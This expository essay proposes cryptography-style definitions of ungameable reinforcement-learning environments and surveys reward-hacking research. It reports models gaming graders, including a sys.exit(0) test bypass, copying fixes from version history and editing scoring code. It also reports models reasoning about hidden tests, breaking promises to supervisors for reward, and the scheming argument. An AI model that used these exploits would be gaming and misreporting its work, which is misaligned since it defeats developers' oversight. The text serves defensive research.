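# Defining ungameable training environments relative to a bounded adversary

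## Training environments, exploits and bounded attackers

A training environment is ungameable if a model cannot earn its reward without doing the task its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers use this method to teach language models programming and other long tasks, but the models often learn to score well without doing the task. Few environments rule that out for every possible model. A weaker standard, drawn from cryptography, allows ways to cheat to exist as long as no attacker with a stated amount of search power can find them.

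### How a grader pays a policy

An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model acts, and a grader that turns the model's behaviour into a number, the reward. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. Researchers call the model in training a policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions. The policy makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm can tell good attempts from bad ones only by their scores. The designers might want a program that works (the true reward), while the grader might score the number of tests the program passes (the proxy reward).

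*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how builders usually make environments for software repair. They take a public code repository, pick an old bug report and its fix, and revert the code to a version from before the fix. The policy receives the bug report and the old code. After it finishes, the grader runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

An exploit is behaviour that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of the wider misbehaviour that can grow out of such cheating, contains a very small one. The task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another. The grader runs a few tests on the function and marks it wrong if any of them raises an error. A policy can submit this:

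```
def is_sublist(lst, sublst):
    import sys
    sys.exit(0)
```

The function ignores both lists. When the first test calls it, it ends the whole program with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "finished without errors". This happens before the test compares any answers, so no error appears and the grader gives full reward. Training then reinforces this submission exactly as it would a real solution.

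Larger environments leak solutions in less obvious ways. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a bug in Django, a web framework, used the version-control system to print the real fix from the repository's history, and then edited the function. The environment's builders had restored the code to its state before the fix but left the history in place.

Such holes are common, and builders miss them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes environments that were audited before training and still needed 305 merged fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of those fixes repaired broken tasks rather than exploits, but public environments in the collection did reveal the names of hidden tests or the upstream fix. The project found that the real test of its environments came when increasingly capable models were trying to maximise reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025),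 from METR, which evaluates frontier models, reports a similar problem. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make them robust to cheating, but newer models still modified the scoring code or found the reference answer. A builder's failure to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a policy won't find one. Theory doesn't help much either, since *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formally defines "ungameable" and finds it a very strong condition.

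### When an honest model and a schemer earn the same

Exploits waste training and spoil measurements, but the main reason to define their absence precisely concerns models' motives. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. It classifies models by their goals. A "training saint" pursues what the reward process rewards. A "training-gamer" understands the reward process and aims at the reward itself, either for its own sake or, if it is a schemer, to gain power. Carlsmith compares them to engineers in a widget factory, one of whom wants to make good widgets while another wants a good performance review, perhaps only to get a raise.

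Take an honest policy, which wants to do the intended task, and a schemer of equal ability. Write $F$ for the set of behaviours that both are able to find, $I$ for those members of $F$ that do the intended task, and $r(b)$ for the proxy reward that behaviour $b$ earns. The honest policy picks the best-paying member of $I$. The schemer picks the best-paying member of $F$. Its advantage is

$$\max_{b \in F} r(b) \; - \; \max_{b \in I} r(b).$$

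Since $I$ lies inside $F$, this is never negative. It is positive only if $F$ contains an exploit that earns more reward than the best honest attempt. Without such an exploit, the schemer does best by doing the task, and the two policies earn the same reward. Carlsmith does not set out the argument this way, but he makes both of the points it rests on. He says that training saints also tend to earn high reward, and that a model that cares about the reward process will "reward hack" where one that cares about the task will not.

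The gap is widest on tasks the policy cannot do honestly, because the second term drops towards zero there. NIST, the US standards institute, reports an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

An exploit need not involve tampering, either. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a model that judges its output. If some of the tests are wrong, a policy that wants to pass only the correct ones gets less reward than it could. A reward-seeker would pass the wrong ones too, and so would a schemer, as long as it needs the reward. Each wrong test therefore pushes training slightly away from the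 motives that the developers intended.

When an honest model and a schemer would earn the same reward, other factors decide which one training produces, and Carlsmith finds considerations on both sides. Schemers are favored because very many long-term goals would give a model reason to scheme, while only a few specific goals make for an honest high performer. Honest models are favored because a schemer has to use some of its computation to reason about why it should play along. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, ten steps of such reasoning in a network that performs 10,000 serial steps per input use about 0.1% of the computation. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs whatever advantage the schemer gets from having a simpler goal, though he adds that both effects could be too small to matter amid the noise of training.

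These magnitudes are the best argument for caring about exploits. A penalty of 0.1% might matter if everything else is equal, but it is negligible next to the gain from an exploit that turns a failed task into a passed one. So an ungameable environment removes the main reason training would favor a schemer, and may leave a slight pressure against one. It does not expose an existing schemer, which does the task like any other model. It also leaves open how a reward-seeker will act where nobody is grading, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true even with a perfect grader.

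### What training does to reasoning about the grader

Two pieces of work from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, suggest that the pressure is real. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the o3 model through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as what hidden tests might check or whether a monitor will notice. Metagaming became more frequent over the run, on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. One narrow form, remarks that the situation looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment evaluations, although this stage of training included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning does not explain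 the trend, because in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming increased while reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

A model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does. They trained two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a checkpoint from late in the run, the copy that expected reward for finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and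 24%, so the gap widened from 16 points to 78. That widening matters more here than the rates themselves, which are weak evidence about the o3 that people used because the beliefs were artificial and the checkpoints had no safety training.

However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very little successful reward hacking over the same stretch of training. Undetected exploits may have earned the reward that drove the change. Or thinking about the grader may earn reward even when the policy does the task, for instance when a bug report leaves out a detail that a hidden test checks. Højmark and colleagues lean towards something like the second explanation, since they describe tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well across many environments. If so, the tie is less exact than the formula implies. A grader-minded policy might find the rewarded behaviour sooner than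 an honest one of equal skill, and a builder would have to close that gap too, by stating in the task everything that the grader checks.

### Security against a limited attacker

The set $F$ in the formula contains the behaviours that a policy can find. An exploit outside $F$ gives a schemer no advantage, however high its reward. A builder who cannot remove every exploit might therefore settle for making the remaining ones too hard to find. Cryptography has long taken a similar approach.

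A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. If the key is short compared with the message, an attacker with unlimited time can always find it by trying every key until one produces readable text. This search fails against the one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as the message, because every possible message corresponds to some key. Such long keys are awkward to share and store, so most systems use short ones that an attacker with enough time could find. Cryptographers call such a cipher secure if every attacker within a stated limit on computation has only a tiny probability of breaking it, since a lucky guess is always possible.

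Vadhan's *Computational Complexity*, a reference article on the underlying theory, separates two ways of making the statement precise. One, asymptotic security, describes what happens as the key grows. Let $n$ be the security parameter, roughly the key length. A scheme is secure if every attacker that runs in polynomial time, meaning at most about $n^c$ steps for some constant $c$, succeeds with only negligible probability. A probability $\varepsilon(n)$ is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. An attacker who repeats a negligible-probability attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success. The definition has the advantage of not depending on anyone's hardware, but it does not guarantee security at any particular key length. A scheme could satisfy it and still be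 easy to break at the key length people use.

Concrete security fixes the key size and gives specific numbers for the attacker's running time and chance of success. A scheme is $(t, \varepsilon)$-secure if every attacker that runs for time at most $t$ succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For example, a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so an attacker that tests $q$ different keys finds the right one with probability $q/2^{128}$. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would test about $3 \times 10^{19}$ in a year, with about a one in $10^{19}$ chance of finding the right one.

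That calculation covers only guessing. Cryptographers measure security more generally in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. A 128-bit key gives 128 bits of security if the best known attack is trying keys, but only 100 if someone finds a shortcut that takes $2^{100}$ steps. The concrete version looks more natural for a training environment, because a builder has one environment and one training run with a finite number of attempts, and usually has no parameter $n$ to increase.

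The belief that no shortcut exists rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is one candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems to be very hard. Another is the function that takes a key and returns a fixed message encrypted under that key, where inverting the function means recovering the key. By definition, inversion must be hard on typical random inputs, because a function that is hard to invert only on rare inputs would be useless for hiding anything.

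Digital signatures are an example of what this one assumption makes possible. A signature is a string that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but no one can feasibly forge it without the secret key. As Vadhan explains, secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. Such results are proved by reductions, which turn any successful attack on a scheme into a method for solving the underlying hard problem. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

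It is unclear whether a definition of this form can be transferred to environments. A cipher's user draws the key at random from an enormous set, and a guess with 127 of its 128 bits right earns nothing. Exploits are mostly things a builder overlooked, not random draws, and a half-working one may earn partial reward that training can build on. Even if the definition can be transferred, it is unclear whether any assumption behind it would hold for a policy much stronger than its auditors, because "the best known attack" means the best one known to the auditors.

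## Stating what counts as an exploit

To define "ungameable", we have to decide what the attacker must produce, and then how hard it should be to produce. The working definition of an exploit, high proxy reward despite failing the intended task, is enough to recognise examples, but a formal definition must also specify what "high" is measured against and what counts as failing.

### Reversed rankings

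The best-known formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. (The conference proceedings print the same paper with "Gaming" in the title.) They compare policies by their return, which is the total reward a policy collects on average, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Write $J_1$ for the true return and $J_2$ for the proxy return. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

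$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under one reward never counts as a reversal.

Consider four policies.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

If the set contains only A, B and C, the rewards are unhackable because the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it fails to separate B from C. Adding D makes the rewards hackable, even though the grader and the task stay the same. D has the lowest true return and the highest proxy return, so the proxy reverses its ranking against all three others.

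It doesn't matter how D gets its 5. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scoring rules from environments whose bugs let an agent bypass the challenge, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. A definition based on returns doesn't need that boundary, because either kind of flaw can produce a reversal.

Roughly, a designer can leave details out of a reward without making it hackable, as long as the omitted details together aren't worth more than any single detail that stays in. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

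### Why the set of policies decides the answer

The main theorems rest on visit counts. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the visit count $\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, \mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

A policy becomes a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and a reward function becomes a direction in that space. The further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return.

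Theorem 1 applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning a region where every sufficiently small change to a policy's action probabilities stays inside the region. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must either rank all policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same return. To see why, suppose the true and proxy rewards point in different directions (ignoring differences that no policy could bring about). Then some small step from a policy inside the region raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, so the policies at the two ends of the step form a reversal. Only rewards that point the same way avoid this, and they rank all policies identically because returns are linear in visit counts.

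The table shows the same effect without D. A policy that flips a weighted coin at the start to choose between C (probability 0.6) and A (probability 0.4) has a true return of 2.2 and a proxy return of 1.6. Policy B has 2 for both, so the proxy ranks B higher even though the mixture has the higher true return. The mixture has to remember its coin flip, but the same conclusion holds by Theorem 1 for policies that look only at the current state, though the proof is harder. Considering only policies close to the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help either, because both of those sets also contain open sets.

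On finite sets, however, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking. The first ranking to reverse must pass through a tie, and the reward at that point is the proxy. The tie between B and C is an example.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in return is a multiple of the same number, so the first tie makes all the policies tie and the resulting proxy is constant. The simplest failure is a set of two policies. A second reward can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or tie them, and none of these gives the proxy described in the original theorem. The correction is minor, and most finite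 sets of policies meet the condition.

A real neural network stores its weights at finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many policies, and Theorem 2 is formally the one that applies. The theorem is of little practical help to a builder, though, because the proxy in its proof may differ only slightly from the true reward, and a builder who could specify the true reward that accurately would have little need for a proxy.

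### Tolerating small reversals

Choosing B over the mixture in the coin-flip reversal loses only 0.2 of true return, which most people would not call an exploit. An obvious fix is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops this idea for errors in the setting rather than in the grader. It compares two transition models, which are rules for what happens after each action. One could describe a simulator and the other the real world. The models are exploitable if they produce a reversal between two policies under the same reward. On any policy set containing an open set, this is again unavoidable unless the models agree on how to rank all the policies or one of them makes all returns equal. The proof compares how the two returns change as the action probabilities change, and yields Theorem 1 as a special case. There is no guarantee like Theorem 2 here for finite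 policy sets.

The relaxed definition counts a reversal only if the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ under both models. Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured in total variation (0 for identical predictions, 1 for predictions with no outcome in common). No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter, is at most

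$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this safe horizon is about 33 steps. A simpler sufficient rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so a task ten times as long needs a simulator a hundred times as accurate. But $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere, so a simulator that is perfect except for one glitch, where it predicts something that could never happen, has $\delta = 1$ and a safe horizon of only $1 + \varepsilon$. Many simulator exploits start from such a glitch, so the formula guarantees little in the cases that worry builders most.

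A tolerance fixes the coin-flip case. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the mixture no longer counts and D still does. But D counts whenever it is in the set, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and they suggest weighting reversals by the chance that training encounters them. They also warn that a hackable pair of rewards is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that we cannot infer from a pair's hackability whether the policy that training produces will do well or badly.

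How exploitable an environment is in practice depends heavily on the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. An attacking model proposed up to three patches per task, each meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted such a patch. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Each of those runs broke 28 or 29 tasks, but together they broke 35, so even one attacker does not find the same exploits every time. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together. A usable definition therefore has to state which finds count as exploits, and then account for how hard they are to find.

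### A fall in true reward during training

One option is to count as an exploit only harm that training actually causes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies graders that accept or reject each response. It assumes the grader accepts every correct response, and it divides accepted responses into correct ones and hacks. Let $p$ be the probability that the grader accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The expected reward is $p$, and the probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected reward nearly doubles, but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

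Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth climb in reward and prove that it contains an earlier and a later policy with this pattern exactly when, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where dots mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks. The right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more responses overall.

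They also produced the pattern in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint was a hack. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

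An advantage of this condition is that it excludes policies that training never reaches, but its result depends on where training starts. In a simpler simulation by the same team, correctness fell throughout when hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses, but rose along with reward when they made up 10%. The condition can also miss heavy gaming. If correct responses rise from 10% to 20% while hacks rise from zero to 70%, true reward has doubled rather than fallen, even though most of the responses that training reinforced were hacks.

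It is also hard to check. The training record contains prompts, responses and the grader's verdicts, and Moya and colleagues prove that it looks the same whether the accepted responses are all correct or include hacks, so someone has to supply correctness labels from outside. In the digit task, a modified training method reached 95.2% correctness with labels for a quarter of the accepted responses.

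### An exploit that pays more than honest work

If the main concern is models' motives, it is better to compare the attacker's policy with honest work. The attacker wins if it finds a policy that fails the task but earns a higher expected proxy return than the best honest policy of equal ability. This makes the schemer's reward advantage the win condition, so if no attacker can win, the schemer and the honest model earn the same reward.

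The comparison has to use expected returns, because a pass-or-fail grader gives a correct solution and an exploit the same reward of 1. An honest policy that succeeds on 80% of its attempts averages 0.8, while an exploit that always works averages 1.

This condition allows some behaviour that a builder would want to fix. For example, one list function ended the program before any test could fail. A policy that can reliably write the real function gains nothing by submitting the fake one, so the fake is not a win, but training can still drift towards it. In the digit task, full correctness labels brought the same model to 97.2% correct answers, so an honest policy within its reach could earn at least 0.972. The hacking policy earned 0.994, an advantage of about 0.02 at most, yet ordinary training left almost no correct answers. A near-tie in reward limits how much training favours a schemer,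 but it doesn't ensure that the model learns the task, so a builder who wants that too has to require it separately.

The comparison fails when the policy cannot do the task honestly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) contains coding tasks with five tests each, four that agree with the written specification and one that contradicts it. Under the instructions, the agent must follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but acceptance requires passing every test. If reward depended on acceptance, every honest policy would earn zero, and any exploit that gained acceptance, however clumsy, would earn more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the source of the impossible benchmarks that NIST described, likewise creates tasks on which any pass implies cheating.

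Those tasks are impossible by design, but a task slightly beyond a model's ability creates the same problem. Developers train on difficult tasks because a model learns little from tasks it always solves. An environment can thus be ungameable for a strong model and gameable for a weaker one that finds the same exploits but can't find the honest solution.

Each repair has a drawback. A builder could reward the model for honestly reporting that it failed, but restoring the tie would require rewarding the report as much as the exploit, and then the model would have no reason to attempt the task. Removing the tasks that the model cannot do requires knowing which ones those are. The simplest repair is a fixed threshold: on tasks without an attainable honest solution, any behaviour that fails the task and earns more than a stated reward counts as a win. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*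 uses a test of cheating that needs no comparison with an honest policy. An agent cheats if it edits the test file, or if its final code passes the contradictory test once the researchers restore the original tests. A fixed threshold identifies gaming, but it does not restore the tie, because cheating still earns more than honesty on those tasks. Other definitions, such as the one by Laidlaw and colleagues restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), replace the best honest policy with a fixed reference policy.

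Disagreements about "failing" matter as much as the choice of threshold.

Under Rajan's definition, a patch is an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. Rajan applied this comparison to 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into another model's training data. Of these, 60.7% differed from the reference on some input, and 19.4% differed on an input that the bug report described. A reviewing model classified only 6.9% as wrong fixes, since many of the other differences were in ordering or formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. The exploit rate for the same data could therefore be 61% or 7%, depending on how one defines the intended task.

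### Does finite evaluation always leave something to game?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no amount of repair will remove reward hacking. They adapt a result from economics, that workers neglect whatever their employer cannot measure, and start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a task's output has $N \geq 2$ dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them.
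3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has finite resources.
5. An agent with $T$ tools faces at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because pairs of tools interact.

The agent in this model cares partly about the evaluation and partly about what the designer wants, in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, where $0 < \lambda < 1$. If the designer gives dimension $i$ weight $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it with weight $r_i$, the agent gives it weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$. If the evaluation doesn't measure the dimension, the agent gives it only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. The agent therefore shifts effort towards the dimensions the evaluation measures.

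Suppose a programmer's output has two equally important qualities, correctness and readability, and the grader measures only correctness. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and set $\lambda = 0.5$ and all the original weights to 1. The best split of effort is 50–50. The programmer weights correctness at 1 and readability at 0.5, so they split their effort 80–20, and total quality is about 5% lower than under the best split.

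The conclusion follows from the axioms, but the second axiom assumes most of what is in dispute. If the task is to factor a large number, for example, a grader can multiply the submitted factors to check the product and reject trivial answers such as 1 times the number itself. If the designers want only the factors, the grader has checked every requirement. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their framework does not apply when quality has one dimension or when evaluation covers every dimension. They call full coverage "technically possible in formal verification" but unrealistic for AI in general.

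They also argue that a grader which outputs a single score covers only one dimension, however much it checks internally, which would rule out even this exception. But the designer's objective in their own model is itself a single number, a weighted sum. A grader that rewarded the agent with exactly that sum would give it no reason to neglect anything. The score needs to respond to everything the designer wants, and a pass-or-fail checker can do this by rejecting any output that misses a requirement.

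The fifth axiom gives a stronger reason for pessimism about agents. With $\alpha = 1$, ten tools produce at least 55 dimensions and a hundred tools at least 5,050, so coverage shrinks towards zero unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the square of the number of tools. The number of dimensions matters less when a grader can check the final result without examining each interaction, but it matters a great deal if the designers also care about side effects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar claim of inevitability, treating reward as a compressed version of richer human goals. The same exception applies, since some tasks lose nothing in the compression.

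Neglecting quality is also not always an exploit. An unreadable program that works completes the task if the task was to write a working program. Whoever writes the definition can narrow the intended task until the grader checks all of it, but the definition then guarantees nothing about what was left out. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward for a narrow task will still be hackable with respect to a true reward that includes everything people value.

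An environment can be gameable even if its grader checks the output completely. A grader for a factoring task may always multiply the submitted factors correctly, but a policy that can overwrite the file holding the grader's verdict can pass without factoring anything.

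## Writing the definition as a search game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between a challenger, which sets up a system, and an attacker, which tries to break it. In the game for digital signatures, the challenger creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker can request signatures on any messages it likes, and it wins if it then produces a valid signature on any other message. The game specifies what the attacker sees, what help it gets and what it must produce, all of which the phrase "hard to forge" leaves open.

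A definition for training environments needs the same parts. The following one is an assembly of standard cryptographic pieces, not an established definition:

1. A generator $G$, which is a program that makes random choices, draws an environment $E$.
2. An attacker $A$ works on $E$ for at most $t$ steps of computation. It may submit up to $q$ attempts to the grader, and it learns what reward each one earns.
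3. The attacker outputs a policy $\pi$.
4. The attacker wins if $\pi$ is an exploit in $E$ by whichever test the builder has chosen, such as earning more than the best honest policy of equal ability.

The family of environments that $G$ draws from is $(t, q, \varepsilon)$-ungameable for a class of attackers if every attacker in the class satisfies

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the probability is over the random choices of the generator, the grader and the attacker. How to count steps and attempts in a real training run is a separate problem, but a small example shows why the definition needs both.

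Suppose a developer has left a debugging password in a grader, so that any submission starting with the password gets full reward. The generator picks the password at random from $2^{40}$ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. If the only way to test a guess is to submit it, an attacker with a million attempts succeeds about one time in a million, however much it computes. Now suppose the setting also contains a file with a scrambled copy of the password, made with a one-way function. The attacker can scramble its own guesses and compare them with the file without submitting anything. With a trillion guesses, it finds the password about 91% of the time.

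Because the definition covers "every attacker", meeting it takes much more than a low measured exploit rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that hardening a set of environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no detectable change in how often models completed the tasks. That is a useful improvement, but the measured rate, like Rajan's, depends on the attacker, so it gives only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

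Models can also search for exploits deliberately. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), policies for a multi-agent game are short programs with access to the object that runs the game. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment and write policies that hack the reward. It wrote five distinct attacks with no further guidance, and all five passed the automatic checks on submitted code. This is close to the game above, since a model reads an environment and returns a policy. The paper concludes that any verification must assume an adversary at least as capable as the model that writes the policies. The definition's class of attackers should therefore include at least the model in training.

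### Why a fixed environment breaks the definition

Many builders have one environment rather than a family. The generator then returns the same $E$ every time, and the definition no longer measures search.

Suppose $E$ has an exploit that takes $\ell$ symbols to write down. A program with the exploit hardcoded can output it in about $\ell$ steps, without searching or making any graded attempts, and it always wins. "Every attacker" includes this program, even if nobody knows which program it is. So if $t$ is at least about $\ell$, the environment is not $(t, q, \varepsilon)$-ungameable for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

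Conversely, an attacker with $t$ steps can't write out anything longer than $t$ symbols. For a fixed environment, then, "no efficient attacker finds an exploit" means almost exactly "no exploit shorter than $t$ exists", and the number of attempts $q$ no longer matters. The weaker standard was meant to permit exploits that exist but are hard to find, but for a fixed environment it permits only exploits that are too long to write down.

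Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn inputs of almost any length into short strings of fixed length. SHA-512, a widely used one, produces 512 bits. Two different inputs with the same output are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, but many systems depend on nobody finding one. *A footnote on collision-resistance* illustrates the difficulty with a toy program that prints two fixed strings and a claim that they collide under SHA-512. Those strings don't actually collide, but since collisions exist, some program of the same form prints a real one.

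Rogaway (2007) argues in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that "SHA-512 is collision-resistant" means nobody knows an efficient algorithm that outputs a collision. It can't mean that no such algorithm exists, because one exists for every such hash function. The claim is therefore about what people know, and claims of that kind seem to lie outside mathematics.

The comparison with environments is imperfect because collisions certainly exist, while a particular environment might have no exploits. But if it has a short one, "hard to find" can only describe the people and models that have looked so far. The main ways to restore a meaningful definition are to draw the environment at random, to prove a different kind of theorem, or to narrow the class of attackers.

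### Drawing the environment after fixing the attacker

Cryptographers usually replace the single hash function with a large family, indexed by a public key. The challenger draws the key only after the attacker's program is fixed. A program that relied on stored collisions would need one for each key, and no program of realistic size could hold $2^{128}$ of them. The generator $G$ likewise draws the environment after the program is fixed. In the password example, a program with one stored password wins with probability $2^{-40}$.

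The timing of the draw affects what the game tests. Bellare and Rogaway's chapter *Hash Functions* describes versions of the collision game that differ in when the attacker learns the key. In the most demanding version, the attacker sees the key before choosing either input. In the least demanding, it must choose both inputs before seeing the key. Its running time is then irrelevant, because the best attacker has the best pair of inputs built in. Likewise, an environment game in which the attacker had to submit its policy before the draw would test only whether one fixed policy works across much of the family, not the attacker's ability to search.

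Some exploits work across many tasks. A list function that ends the program with exit code 0 works on any task whose grader treats a clean exit as a pass, so drawing another such task doesn't stop it. Randomness helps only if different draws require different exploits.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* how much the order of moves can matter. In their game, an attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one trigger input but stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. Defence would be hopeless if the attacker could choose the trigger, so the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to the original function.

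To see why the commitment matters, consider functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker that knew the trigger in advance could pick an original that outputs 1 on the trigger and an altered version that outputs 1 on a random other input. Whichever version the defender received, it would almost always see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated input, and could only guess. Training environments face an equivalent danger when a model helps write the generator's templates and is later trained on the results, because the model could have prepared for the draw.

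Even when the order is right, random draws give a guarantee about the family and not about any one member. Rogaway complains that NIST never claimed to have drawn SHA-1, an older hash function, from a family. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, add that people use specific ciphers, and that cryptanalysts have little reason to study imaginary variants. A builder can generate a family of arithmetic puzzles from a template, but a bug report from a real repository is one of a kind. The guarantee is also an average. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one environment in a hundred could have an exploit that every attacker finds immediately, or about 100 environments in a training set of 10,000.

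For a large fixed collection, a builder could instead require that no attacker exploit many more environments than it could have stored exploits for, but this is useless against large models. A terabyte of weights has room for eight billion exploits of 1,000 bits each, far more than any realistic collection would need. The requirement is similar to one in *Multi-Collision Resistance*, where Bitansky, Paneth and Kalai (2017) work with hash functions that have no key. They let the attacker store some collisions and require only that it can't find many more colliding inputs than its stored information could hold.

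### Stating an explicit reduction

Rogaway keeps the single fixed hash function and changes the form of the theorem. In the traditional form, if an effective attack on a protocol exists, then so does an effective algorithm for finding collisions. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, since the collision-finding algorithm exists whether or not anyone can attack the protocol. Rogaway instead writes out the reduction as an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision with little extra computation, so nobody can break the protocol as long as nobody can find a collision.

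His simplest example is a signature scheme that signs the hash of a message instead of the message itself. Suppose an attacker $A$ forges a signature on a new message. If that message has the same hash as one that was signed earlier, the two messages are a collision. Otherwise, the attacker has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Rogaway writes down a collision finder $C$ and a forger $B$ that run $A$ and watch for these two cases. Their chances of success add up to at least $A$'s:

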